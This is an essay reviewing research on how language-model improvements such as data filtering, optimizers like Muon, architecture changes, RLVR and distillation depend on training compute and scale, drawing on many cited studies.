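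On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept pages containing at least two very common English words, such as "the" or "of", which left half the tokens. The strictest, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1%. The raw text gave the worst results in the runs with the least compute and the best results in the runs with the most. Models with 330 million or more parameters eventually did better on raw text than on any filtered version, and larger models did so sooner. Even with long training, a model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of ever doing better on raw text than on the looser filters' output.

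They then increased the sample size and compared raw text with text filtered by RefinedWeb, which keeps 13%. For a model with a billion parameters, raw text became better after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion. For a model with 80 million parameters, raw text never became better on the largest sample. They extrapolated from these crossover points to the whole archive in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes over the text. By both estimates, raw text would overtake filtered text near 10³⁰ FLOP.

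The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two assumptions describe very different runs. At 10³⁰ FLOP, 600 tokens per parameter means a model of about 17 trillion parameters trained on the archive about 40 times over, whereas four passes means a model about ten times larger. Both assumptions also require extrapolating to a full archive 24,000 times the size of the largest sample. The crossing would take 2,000 times the compute of the largest runs, which Mohri and colleagues put at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, citing a 2025 estimate. They also cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, and they expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck.

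### Why large models can use poor text

One reason is that a strict filter leaves too little to learn from. DCLM-Baseline reduced the smallest sample to about 14 million tokens, so a run of 10 billion tokens would go through the same text about 700 times. Scarcity is only part of the explanation, because large models still did better on the raw text when the researchers gave the strict filter 100 million tokens instead.

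The other reason is that large models can learn from text that makes small models worse. The researchers added web pages with their words in random order to the raw sample. Such pages can still be useful because a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". The added pages made the smallest model worse, but after about 11 billion training tokens, a model with 330 million parameters did better with them than without them. The exception was when the scrambled text was eight times the size of the original sample, in which case the larger model had not caught up by the end of training.

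Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough network can process bad text in components that don't interfere with the rest. They illustrate this with a linear model that has to learn several unrelated tasks at once. The model's rank r limits how many independent patterns it can represent, and its lowest achievable error is

noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

where the σ's measure the strength of the patterns, from strongest to weakest. A model of low rank has to give up the weakest patterns, so junk can crowd out something useful. Once the rank is at least the number of tasks, the extra terms vanish and the junk costs nothing.

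False text would be a bigger problem than irrelevant text, because a model will learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if it reads that often enough. In a small check on four school and university subjects, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one. All the experiments used dense models without synthetic data or post-training, so the crossing point could be different for the models that companies sell.

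### A threshold that moves with compute

Developers can loosen a data filter as compute grows instead of dropping it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study at Apple, ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and compared models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of the text. The best share to keep rose with training compute C, as C^0.25 in the Nemotron-CC collection and C^0.14 in DCLM-RefinedWeb, so ten times the compute multiplies it by about 1.8 and 1.4 respectively. On Nemotron-CC, the top 3% worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP. Extrapolating the fitted curves suggests that the top 30% would work best at 10²³ FLOP, though the largest runs used only about 10²².

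None of these runs repeated text, so a shortage of text cannot explain the shift. When the researchers held the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only trained it longer, the best share rose much more slowly. That fits the result with raw Common Crawl, where model size was also the deciding factor.

The benefit of keeping only the top 3% of the ranked text therefore disappears in larger runs, but the ranking method is still useful with a looser threshold. Keeping the top 10% reduced compute by a factor of 4.7 compared with no filtering, averaged across the range tested.

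### The bitter lesson

The title of the Common Crawl study refers to *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first, but general methods that use more computation later overtake these systems. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. A filter fits the pattern because it relies on a person's judgement of which text is good instead of what a model could learn from the text.

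The essay is an interpretation of history and gives no way to predict when a particular method will fall behind. The crossing points make that prediction possible for one kind of method. The lesson also applies to only some improvements. It gives a reason to expect hand-made rules to lose their value, but an optimizer contains hardly any knowledge about language, so the lesson gives little indication of whether a better optimizer should stop helping at larger scale.

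### Optimizers that seemed to fade

Optimizers are harder to judge because a badly tuned optimizer looks just like one that has stopped working. AdamW, long the standard, adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon, SOAP and several other newer optimizers treat each matrix of weights as a whole. Papers introducing a new optimizer have often claimed that it trains models twice as fast.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the text that Chinchilla scaling recommends. They tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped. Much of the advantage claimed over AdamW then disappeared. In one widely copied recipe, correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. The best optimizers were 1.4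 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, measured by how much more text AdamW needed to reach the same loss. They fitted a curve to 16 runs and predicted from it that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. However, for a model of a given size, the speed-up rose with more training text.

Fully tuning every optimizer at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings from smaller runs. They checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. If the predicted settings suited AdamW better than Muon, some of the decline in Muon's advantage would be due to tuning rather than scale.

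Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that this kind of error explains the disagreement between studies. They tuned each optimizer at 190 million parameters and used two scaling rules to set the hyperparameters for larger models. One rule adjusts the learning rate so that a training step changes each layer's output by a similar amount at any width. The other makes weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, inversely proportional to width. With both rules, Muon, SOAP and a third optimizer, Shampoo, kept a gain of about 1.4x up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled Muon by a rule that works well for AdamW, its gain at the largest size fell below 1.1x, close to the figure in the benchmark. They explain that such small errors matter because, if loss falls with an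 exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in compute.

The benchmark's lead author has since traced the decline to weight decay as well. In networks with normalization layers, multiplying a weight matrix by a constant barely changes the output, so learning depends on how fast the matrix changes direction. A step of a given length turns a large matrix less than a small one, so weight decay indirectly controls the turning speed by controlling the size of the weights. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) fixed the size of each matrix and each step instead. At 1.2 billion parameters, this version of Muon was 20–30% faster than AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. It also reached a lower loss than AdamW in one comparison at 8 billion parameters, although the researchers chose the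 settings for both runs by hand.

Poor tuning can even reverse the apparent trend with scale. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, tested a variant of Muon that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. In the smallest models, the variant's advantage was equivalent to 1.52x the compute when both versions used the same settings, but only 1.03x when both were properly tuned. As the models grew eightfold, the advantage under shared settings shrank by about a third, while the advantage after tuning grew by more than 40%. Someone who tested only the shared settings would have concluded that the variant loses value with scale. These models had at most 15 million active parameters, and the two larger sizes had one run per setting, so the growth may not continue.

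Large runs also differ from small ones in ways that favour Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that AdamW gains less and less from larger batches (more text per training step), while Muon continues to benefit. The researchers used Muon to train a 72-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, with twice AdamW's batch size. But each Muon step takes longer. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) covers image-generation networks of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon led at every size after a given number of steps, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time.

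Developers have used Muon to train large models. Moonshot AI used a variant for Kimi K2, Microsoft used Muon for the 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2, and DeepSeek-V4 uses a more accurate version of Muon's central calculation, according to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026). These choices don't show how much Muon helps, but they are hard to reconcile with the prediction that it falls behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Optimizers that use only the sign of each update are a better example of an improvement that may lose its value at larger scale. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov et al., 2025) found that they could beat AdamW with large batches in small models, but not in a model with 720 million parameters.

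### Architectures that did not transfer

Many changes to the Transformer fail when people other than their inventors try them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 changes in one codebase, and most brought no improvement. All the models had about 220 million parameters, so they tested whether the changes work in a new setting, but not whether they work at larger scale.

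*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures in models of 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The best architecture changed with size, and the ordinary Transformer improved most steadily. The Evolved Transformer, found by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary one at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher loss at the largest (1.55 against 1.49), despite using more compute there.

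One result in the same study misleadingly suggests that mixture-of-experts models lose their advantage at larger scale. The largest version of the Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, did worse than the second largest, but Tay and colleagues warned in a footnote that they had scaled the largest one poorly. Later experiments found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute.

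The closest recent equivalent is a Tencent study, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 newer modifications at 1.2 billion parameters (its count of 20 includes the unmodified baseline). The researchers scored the models on 12 benchmarks and used repeated runs to estimate how much scores vary by chance. After they corrected for the number of tests, two modifications clearly helped and five clearly hurt. One of the two that helped, HybridNorm, changes where the network normalizes its numbers. It broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

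All the models used the same training recipe, with no tuning for individual modifications, so the recipe may have caused some of the failures. One clear failure was a design that Kimi's developers had proposed that same year. It might need other settings or a larger model, or it might not work.

### Counting entries and exits

An improvement loses its value if it beats the current recipe at one scale, with good tuning, and loses to it at a larger one. Most failures to transfer don't meet this standard. A modification that doesn't help at 1.2 billion parameters may never have helped at any size outside its inventors' own set-up. Strict filters meet the standard reasonably well. The sign-based optimizers and the Evolved Transformer probably do too, but Muon probably doesn't.

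Tencent's 3-billion-parameter runs give the closest thing to a count of both the modifications that stop helping at larger scale and those that start. Zhao and colleagues retested 12 of the modifications at that size. Eight had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, though not all by more than chance would produce. Seven of these scored above it again, and the eighth, HybridNorm, failed to train. The other four had scored below the baseline at 1.2 billion. At 3 billion, two scored below it again and two failed to train. So one modification stopped helping and none clearly started, although a combination of two common components went from a gain within the noise at 1.2 billion to first place at 3 billion. But compute rose less than tenfold between the two sizes, too little to expect much change in which modifications help.

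A fading improvement affects the pool differently once developers have adopted it. An unused optimizer leaves the pool when its gain drops below one. But if a filter in the standard recipe starts to hurt, the option of loosening it adds an improvement to the pool. Growth in compute therefore creates work for researchers by making old choices wrong, as it did with the mistaken rule for dividing compute between model size and text. Some of the resulting progress only repairs damage that would have grown with every larger run.

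If an optimizer with a 1.4x gain stops helping at larger scale, a developer loses at most that factor, because they can go back to AdamW. A gain that rises with compute, like the Transformer's, has no such limit. It is therefore plausible that the total value of improvements grows with compute, but this depends on a few large ones. There is better evidence that new improvements replace old ones, especially settings and thresholds, and no good evidence that the number of available improvements is growing.

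None of these studies set out to count both the improvements that fade at larger scale and those that work only there. Such a count is difficult because researchers usually try an idea on small models and drop it if it fails, so there is no record of whether it would have worked in a large one. Undiscovered ideas cannot be sampled. A fair count of known ideas would have to include those that failed in small models and retune every idea at the larger size. That would take a lot of compute. Even a benchmark of eleven optimizers had enough for a full search at 1.2 billion parameters for only one of them.

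## Has more compute opened new kinds of research?

Larger training runs have made several new kinds of research practical, though most of these began as old ideas that had worked only on narrow tasks. The best example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the method behind current reasoning models. Researchers had the basic idea by 2016. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that RLVR worked on very large language models but not on its smaller ones, and within months other groups had it working on small models. A change like this gives researchers a whole family of methods to develop, so a count of individual optimizers and data filters would miss it.

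### Learning from successful attempts

RLVR starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict text and can solve some problems some of the time. The model writes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum or a coding task with tests. The program usually gives a correct attempt a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. Nobody has to write a solution, because the model learns from whatever reasoning led it to the right answer.

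In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's researchers had the model make 16 attempts at each question and scored each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to repeat an attempt, and a negative one makes it less likely. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9 and that of each failure is about −0.26. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

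A weak base model therefore gives the method very little to reinforce. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. That is about 1.6% when p is 0.1%, and about 81% when p is 10%. DeepSeek used 32 questions in each training step, so the model would have solved at least one question about every two steps at 0.1%, and about 26 questions in every step at 10%. Extra attempts can make up for a weak model, but at 0.1% it would take about 1,700 attempts per question to reach 81%.

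This calculation treats all problems as equally hard. Real collections include easier ones, so a weak model can often start somewhere, and the transition is more gradual than the two figures suggest. Easier problems don't help if the model can't solve any of them. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) compared four training methods on an artificial task that the base model could not solve. None learned anything, even though two ran for about five times as long as the others. All four learned the task in a setting where the base model succeeded about 20% of the time.

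A larger model is only one way to solve this. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used programming problems that the model never fully solved, and gave partial credit for each test its code passed. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the model's attempts fully solved a problem, but it earned some reward. The researchers then switched back to all-or-nothing rewards, and the model eventually solved nearly all the problems.

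### An idea that needed a better starting point

In *Neural Symbolic Machines*, Liang, Berant and colleagues (2016) trained a small network to turn questions into database queries, rewarding it for the answers its queries returned. Because the network started from random weights, it rarely produced a correct query and so received almost no training signal. To solve this, they first searched widely for queries that worked, starting with short ones, and then gave the best query for each question a fixed share of the training. The results were the best at the time among systems trained only on questions and answers, but they covered only a single database.

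By 2022, a pretrained language model could produce the first successes itself. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked a model with 6 billion parameters to reason step by step, trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeated this. When the model failed, they showed it the answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there. The model began with below 1% accuracy on two-digit addition, and after 16 rounds it got 89.5% of sums of up to five digits right. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, was too weak to start the process.

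DeepSeek's model had 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run used about 101,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute for pretraining according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). Earlier attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model had failed. These models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Large gains appeared only with models of 32 billion parameters or more, and DeepSeek advised other researchers to use large models when testing the method.

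That advice soon looked too strong. The table combines DeepSeek's own scores with some from *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce its results. "Imitation" means training a model on text generated by DeepSeek-R1, the company's finished reasoning model.

| Model | Parameters | Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero | 7 billion | RLVR | 22.3% |
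| Oat-Zero-7B | 7 billion | RLVR | 43.3% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 7 billion | RLVR | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | 32 billion | RLVR | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | Imitation | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | Imitation | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671 billion | RLVR | 77.9% |

DeepSeek trained the first model in the table, starting from a mathematics model released in August 2024. The ordinary chat version of that model scored 7.9%. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, so the base model could not have learned from a reasoning model's output. By May 2025, Xiaomi's MiMo, with 7 billion parameters, had overtaken DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter RLVR model. The groups used different base models and recipes, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that 7 billion parameters can be enough. The method needs a base model that already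 succeeds often enough, and better training data can provide that as well as size can.

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, used the method to train an even smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over seven benchmarks, rose from 9.2% to 35.2% in the best run, and a full run cost at most $140. All-or-nothing rewards did worst with every random seed, and partial credit for overlapping words did better. The developer of the original model has not documented how it was made. If larger models wrote some of its training text, its success still depended on large training runs that others paid for.

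### Do large models gain more from it?

Small models can now use RLVR, but they may still gain less from it. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing recipes, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems. They described each recipe with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

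A recipe with a low ceiling can lead early and fall behind later. Suppose two recipes both start at 0.20 and have a B of 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and gets halfway from its start to its ceiling after 2,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.61 and gets halfway after 5,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the first is at 0.30 and the second at 0.27. After 16,000, the first is at 0.47 and the second at 0.51.

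Khatri and colleagues found reversals of this kind. Large batches of problems did worse than small ones early in training but better later. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its progress at first but raised its performance ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, not counting the extra compute used to pretrain it. Once the researchers combined the best choices, the differences between recipes shrank, and undoing any one choice mostly made training less efficient and hardly changed the ceiling.

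The ceilings are less certain than the reversals. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most runs end long before the curve flattens, and that a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits them about as well as the curve does. For mathematics, both formulas gave highly reliable predictions only up to about twice the compute used for the fit.

The most direct recent evidence comparing weak and strong base models comes from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, using models with 20 to 680 million parameters. Models with a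 lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. With a small total compute budget, continuing to pretrain worked better than switching early to reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for the smallest model. The same pattern appeared in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

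These results show a steady rise in what reinforcement learning achieves as the base model improves, with no sudden threshold. The rise may also level off. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied one recipe to models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their formula for learning efficiency is

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

where N is the number of parameters and K_max is a limit that efficiency approaches as N grows. Efficiency rose with size throughout, but only slightly beyond 32 billion parameters. For a given amount of compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one, because it could complete more training steps.

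Larger models may also be able to use the method on tasks where no program can check the answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes training models on such tasks, including fiction writing, by comparing pairs of their answers. At 14 billion parameters, the trained model beat its own base model in 75.2% of comparisons. At 0.6 billion, it won 54.6%, only slightly above the 50% that would mean no improvement. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a related method. Single-attempt scores improved at every size, but the chance of solving a problem within several attempts improved clearly only at 4 and 8 billion parameters.

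Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything that the base model could not already do. According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), several studies found that it raises the success rate of a single attempt, but that the base model solves more problems if given enough attempts. In one count on two mathematics benchmarks, at most 1% of problems were solvable only by the reinforcement-learned model, even with up to 1,024 attempts. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that training on easy puzzles mostly strengthened moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also strengthened wrong ones. If reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities reliable, RLVR depends more on scale, because pretraining limits what it can achieve.

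Nobody has measured a compute-equivalent gain for RLVR across scales, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer. In the Forethought note, Tillman thinks the gain probably grows with compute but calls the evidence inconclusive. He says a clean experiment would be difficult because reinforcement learning comes after many other training stages, each with its own choices. Its main value may also lie in tasks unlike the ones used in training, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

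### Reasoning, long texts and distillation

RLVR also made it much more productive to let a model use more compute when it answers. Before 2022, researchers had already trained models to write out intermediate steps, using worked explanations and "scratchpads" for arithmetic, and had found that a few worked examples in a prompt could improve a large model's answers. But the resulting reasoning was short. During DeepSeek's training run, the answers grew to thousands of tokens, and the model began to check its own work and try alternatives, although nobody had shown it how.

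Older models gained little from extra compute when answering questions. Taking a majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% with one answer. Each answer in a vote is generated separately, so it can't correct mistakes in the others. Researchers have since studied how long a model should reason and how to stop it from reasoning too long, questions that hardly arose when answers were short.

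Long reasoning also depends on a long context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), traces this line of work to multi-query attention, which saved memory but made answers somewhat worse. Later designs recovered most of the lost quality. Another method, YaRN, let developers train mostly on short texts and then adapt the model to long ones with fairly little compute. Memory was the main obstacle, so when these ideas became useful depended on text length and hardware as well as training compute. Byrnes thinks the innovations were very important but could find no figure for their value. One sign of their value is that accuracy and answer length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens during its training run.

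Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, goes back to at least 2015. It can work at almost any scale, but the small model can learn only what some larger model can already do. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1, to train smaller models. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME, three times GPT-4o's score. At 32 billion parameters, the distilled model scored 72.6%, while one trained with RLVR scored 47.0%. These results suggest that a large model was needed to discover long reasoning but that a much smaller one can use it. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason running a model of a given quality has become about three times cheaper each year. Synthetic data in general, meaning training text written by AI, also depends on a good source. *STaR* was already using it in 2022.

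### Large clusters and many agents

Training on thousands of chips creates problems that a single machine does not have. In reinforcement learning, developers often use some chips to write attempts and others to update the model. The two sets of chips run different software, which gives slightly different probabilities for the same text. Khatri and colleagues found that calculating the last layer with more precise numbers reduced this mismatch and, in one set-up, raised the estimated ceiling on performance from 0.52 to 0.61. They also tested another group's scheme, in which the chips that write attempts keep working while the model is updated. It reached about the same ceiling with much less idle time. Researchers would have had no reason to look for either improvement on a system that did not divide the work this way.

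A task that once needed a huge cluster can also stop needing one. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips, according to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020). Much of what people had learned about coordinating 16,000 cores was then no longer needed for that task.

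The case for systems of many cooperating agents is the weakest, because it has no measurements behind it and rests mostly on the analogy in Forethought's note between organising ten people and organising ten thousand. The larger group would probably gain more in total, even if its size made nothing new possible. If good organisation makes everyone 50% more productive, it adds the work of 5 people to the small group and of 5,000 to the large one. For the space of improvements to grow, the large group would need a bigger proportional gain, or methods that are useless to the small one. Large organisations do have such methods, such as separate departments and standard procedures. But the number of agents depends on the compute available for running models, and a developer could add agents without training a larger model.

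### Ideas that waited for hardware

Hooker argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, and that good ideas that don't suit them can look like failures for decades. Her main example is the deep neural network. Backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust each weight, dates from 1963, and other researchers reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. In 1989, researchers combined it with convolutional networks, which are well suited to images, but deep networks took about two more decades to become widely accepted. Neural networks need enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once, while ordinary processors handled one instruction at a time and lost time fetching data from memory. Graphics chips, designed for games and films, were good at doing many such multiplications at once.

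The history of RLVR fits this account fairly well. The principle existed in 2016, but no model succeeded often enough for it to work. On this reading, scale reveals research directions that were already good.

An old idea that starts to work only at a larger scale still adds to the pool, which weakens this objection to the claim that the pool is growing. The objection is stronger against the expectation that the pool will keep growing, because if more compute mainly makes a backlog of old ideas workable, that backlog could run out. But it is easy to find a precursor to a successful method in hindsight, and the precursor rarely contains the research that followed. The 2016 work on database queries, for example, did not show how to stop a model from reasoning for too long.

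Hooker's argument also implies that growth in one kind of hardware can close off research directions. Capsule networks, a design meant to help image models cope with rotated objects, use operations poorly suited to chips built around large matrix multiplications, though they might have failed on other hardware too. Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware, so the directions compute has closed are harder to count than those it has opened.

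### Work that starts again with each new system

Byrnes offers a more mundane explanation for why there is always more to do. Much engineering work fits a model to a particular set of chips, for example by storing numbers with fewer bits or dividing the work differently, and some of it has to be redone when the chips or the model change. This work never runs out, but the gains on each system are limited, because chips cannot be busy more than 100% of the time and a number cannot take up less than one bit. Byrnes guesses that such work might make a hasty first version 20 times more efficient, and that a gain of perhaps 3x might remain after the easy improvements are made. He has never trained a language model and these figures are rough, but the limit exists even if they are wrong.

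He gives an example of how such work can look like steady progress. A company uses its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilization drops to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. Training is now 1.5 times as efficient as it was after the purchase, but no more efficient than before it. Anyone who counts that 1.5x as algorithmic progress, and also counts all the new chips as growth in compute, counts the same gain twice.

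The ceiling argument applies well to work on communication between chips, but not to RLVR or distillation, which let models do things they could not do before. Byrnes himself puts RLVR in a separate category of changes that efficiency figures do not measure.

### Created, revealed or repeated?

An experiment could separate these explanations better than dates can. Researchers would run the new method at the old scale and the old method at the new scale, tuning both properly. If the new method worked at the old scale, it was available before the larger runs. If the old method worked at the new scale, larger runs revealed its value. If only the new method worked, and only at the new scale, the improvement required both more compute and a new idea.

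Researchers have done parts of this test for RLVR. New recipes have recently worked on small models, with 7 billion and 0.8 billion parameters, but the base models may have learned from text that larger models wrote. A cleaner test would pretrain a model with a 2019 budget, using only text from before 2019, and then apply the recipes of 2026, including partial credit. The other half of the test would apply the unchanged *STaR* method to a strong base model from 2025. If that produced long reasoning and large gains, most of the credit for RLVR would belong to better base models, and much less to the reinforcement-learning research done since *STaR*.

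Repeated work needs a different test: whether a gain survives the next change of hardware or model size. If the share of chip time in use returns to about 60% after every expansion, engineers are only recovering what each expansion lost. If it settles higher each time, or if a method built for one cluster also saves compute on the next, they have made a lasting improvement. Developers have the records to check this, but they rarely publish them.

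## Do improvements for large models have to be found in large experiments?

Most of the best-known improvements to language models first showed promise in small experiments. Confirming that they worked in bigger models usually took more compute, and getting their full benefit took a large training run. People who argue about whether progress needs large amounts of compute often treat discovering an improvement, confirming it and getting its full benefit as a single step.

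The Transformer was found in much smaller experiments than the training runs that now benefit from it. Its inventors reported training a base model with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and a bigger one with 2.3 × 10¹⁹, and these matched or beat the best translation systems of 2017. Other developers later confirmed its advantage in much larger runs. The full gain probably keeps growing with the compute used in the largest runs, now about 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute had stopped growing in 2017, researchers would still have had the Transformer, but they would have missed most of its value.

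The unlocking model includes the stronger claim that growth in compute helps researchers find improvements as well as benefit from them. But if small experiments can identify the methods that will matter at larger scale, a developer with modest compute can search much of the growing pool of improvements in advance.

### The case that large advances need large compute

In *LLM-e Guess*, Foley, Guo and colleagues (2025) ask whether language models could keep improving if hardware stopped growing. They distinguish scale-independent improvements (which they call "compute-independent") from compute-dependent ones, which help a lot at high compute but help little or even hurt at low compute. They exclude methods meant mainly to make larger runs possible, such as software for splitting training across many chips.

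They estimated the gains from seven advances, mostly using published results:

| Advance | Estimated gain | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10–50x | Dependent |
| Mixture of experts | 7–11x | Dependent |
| Sparse attention | 4.84x | Dependent |
| Multi-query attention | 1x in training, up to 12.1x in use | Dependent |
| FlashAttention | 2–4x | Independent |
| Rotary encoding | 1.7x | Independent |
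| Layer normalization | 1.67x | Independent |

Sparse attention reduces computation by using only some of the earlier tokens when processing each one. FlashAttention does the ordinary attention calculation in chunks that fit in a chip's fastest memory, which saves time without changing the result.

Henry Josephson, one of the paper's five authors, concluded from this work in a newsletter for Epoch AI that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute "to develop and validate", and that compute-dependent advances made up perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. That share looks too high. If we multiply the seven estimates together, the compute-dependent ones account for about 77% of the training gain on a logarithmic scale, less than the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to scale-dependent changes.

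The group also ran tests on a scaled-down GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, while full training of the standard version takes about 600,000. Layer normalization gave a gain of 2.2x to 2.4x, and rotary encoding gave 1.4x to 1.5x. The two combined with FlashAttention gave about 3.5x. Multi-query attention was slightly worse than the baseline at the halfway point (0.91x) and never reached the baseline's final loss.

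The detailed results put the combined gain at only 3.0x to 3.1x because they mistakenly count higher chip utilization as extra compute. The FlashAttention run used 15.0% of the chip's peak speed for 250 minutes and the baseline used 11.3% for 330 minutes, so both performed almost the same number of operations. Correcting for this brings the combined gain back to about 3.5x. So a developer restricted to small runs could have found and used some worthwhile improvements, and Josephson accepts this.

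### Large advances with small beginnings

The tests tell us very little about the largest advances, because multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent method among them. The group left out mixture of experts because its model was too small, and dropped sparse attention after trouble implementing it. (A rough version had given a gain of about 0.5x.)

Loss was also the wrong measure for multi-query attention, which was designed to speed up text generation. It already did this in 2019. In the original translation experiments, it cut the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, the 12.1x in the table. A simple calculation would have given the saving for larger models, because the method cuts the memory for stored attention data by a factor equal to the number of attention heads.

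The Transformer's place in the table is even harder to defend. Foley and colleagues based their estimate of a 10–50x gain on the 2017 experiments. The base model used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the best earlier system for English-to-French used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, about 23 times as much. The bigger model used about a fiftieth of the compute of a rival that combined several networks, though that comparison probably exaggerates the gain. Still, the Transformer had a large advantage at a tiny scale. By Josephson's own definition, an advance is compute-independent if its benefits appear at small scale and continue or accelerate as scale increases, so the Transformer should be classed as compute-independent.

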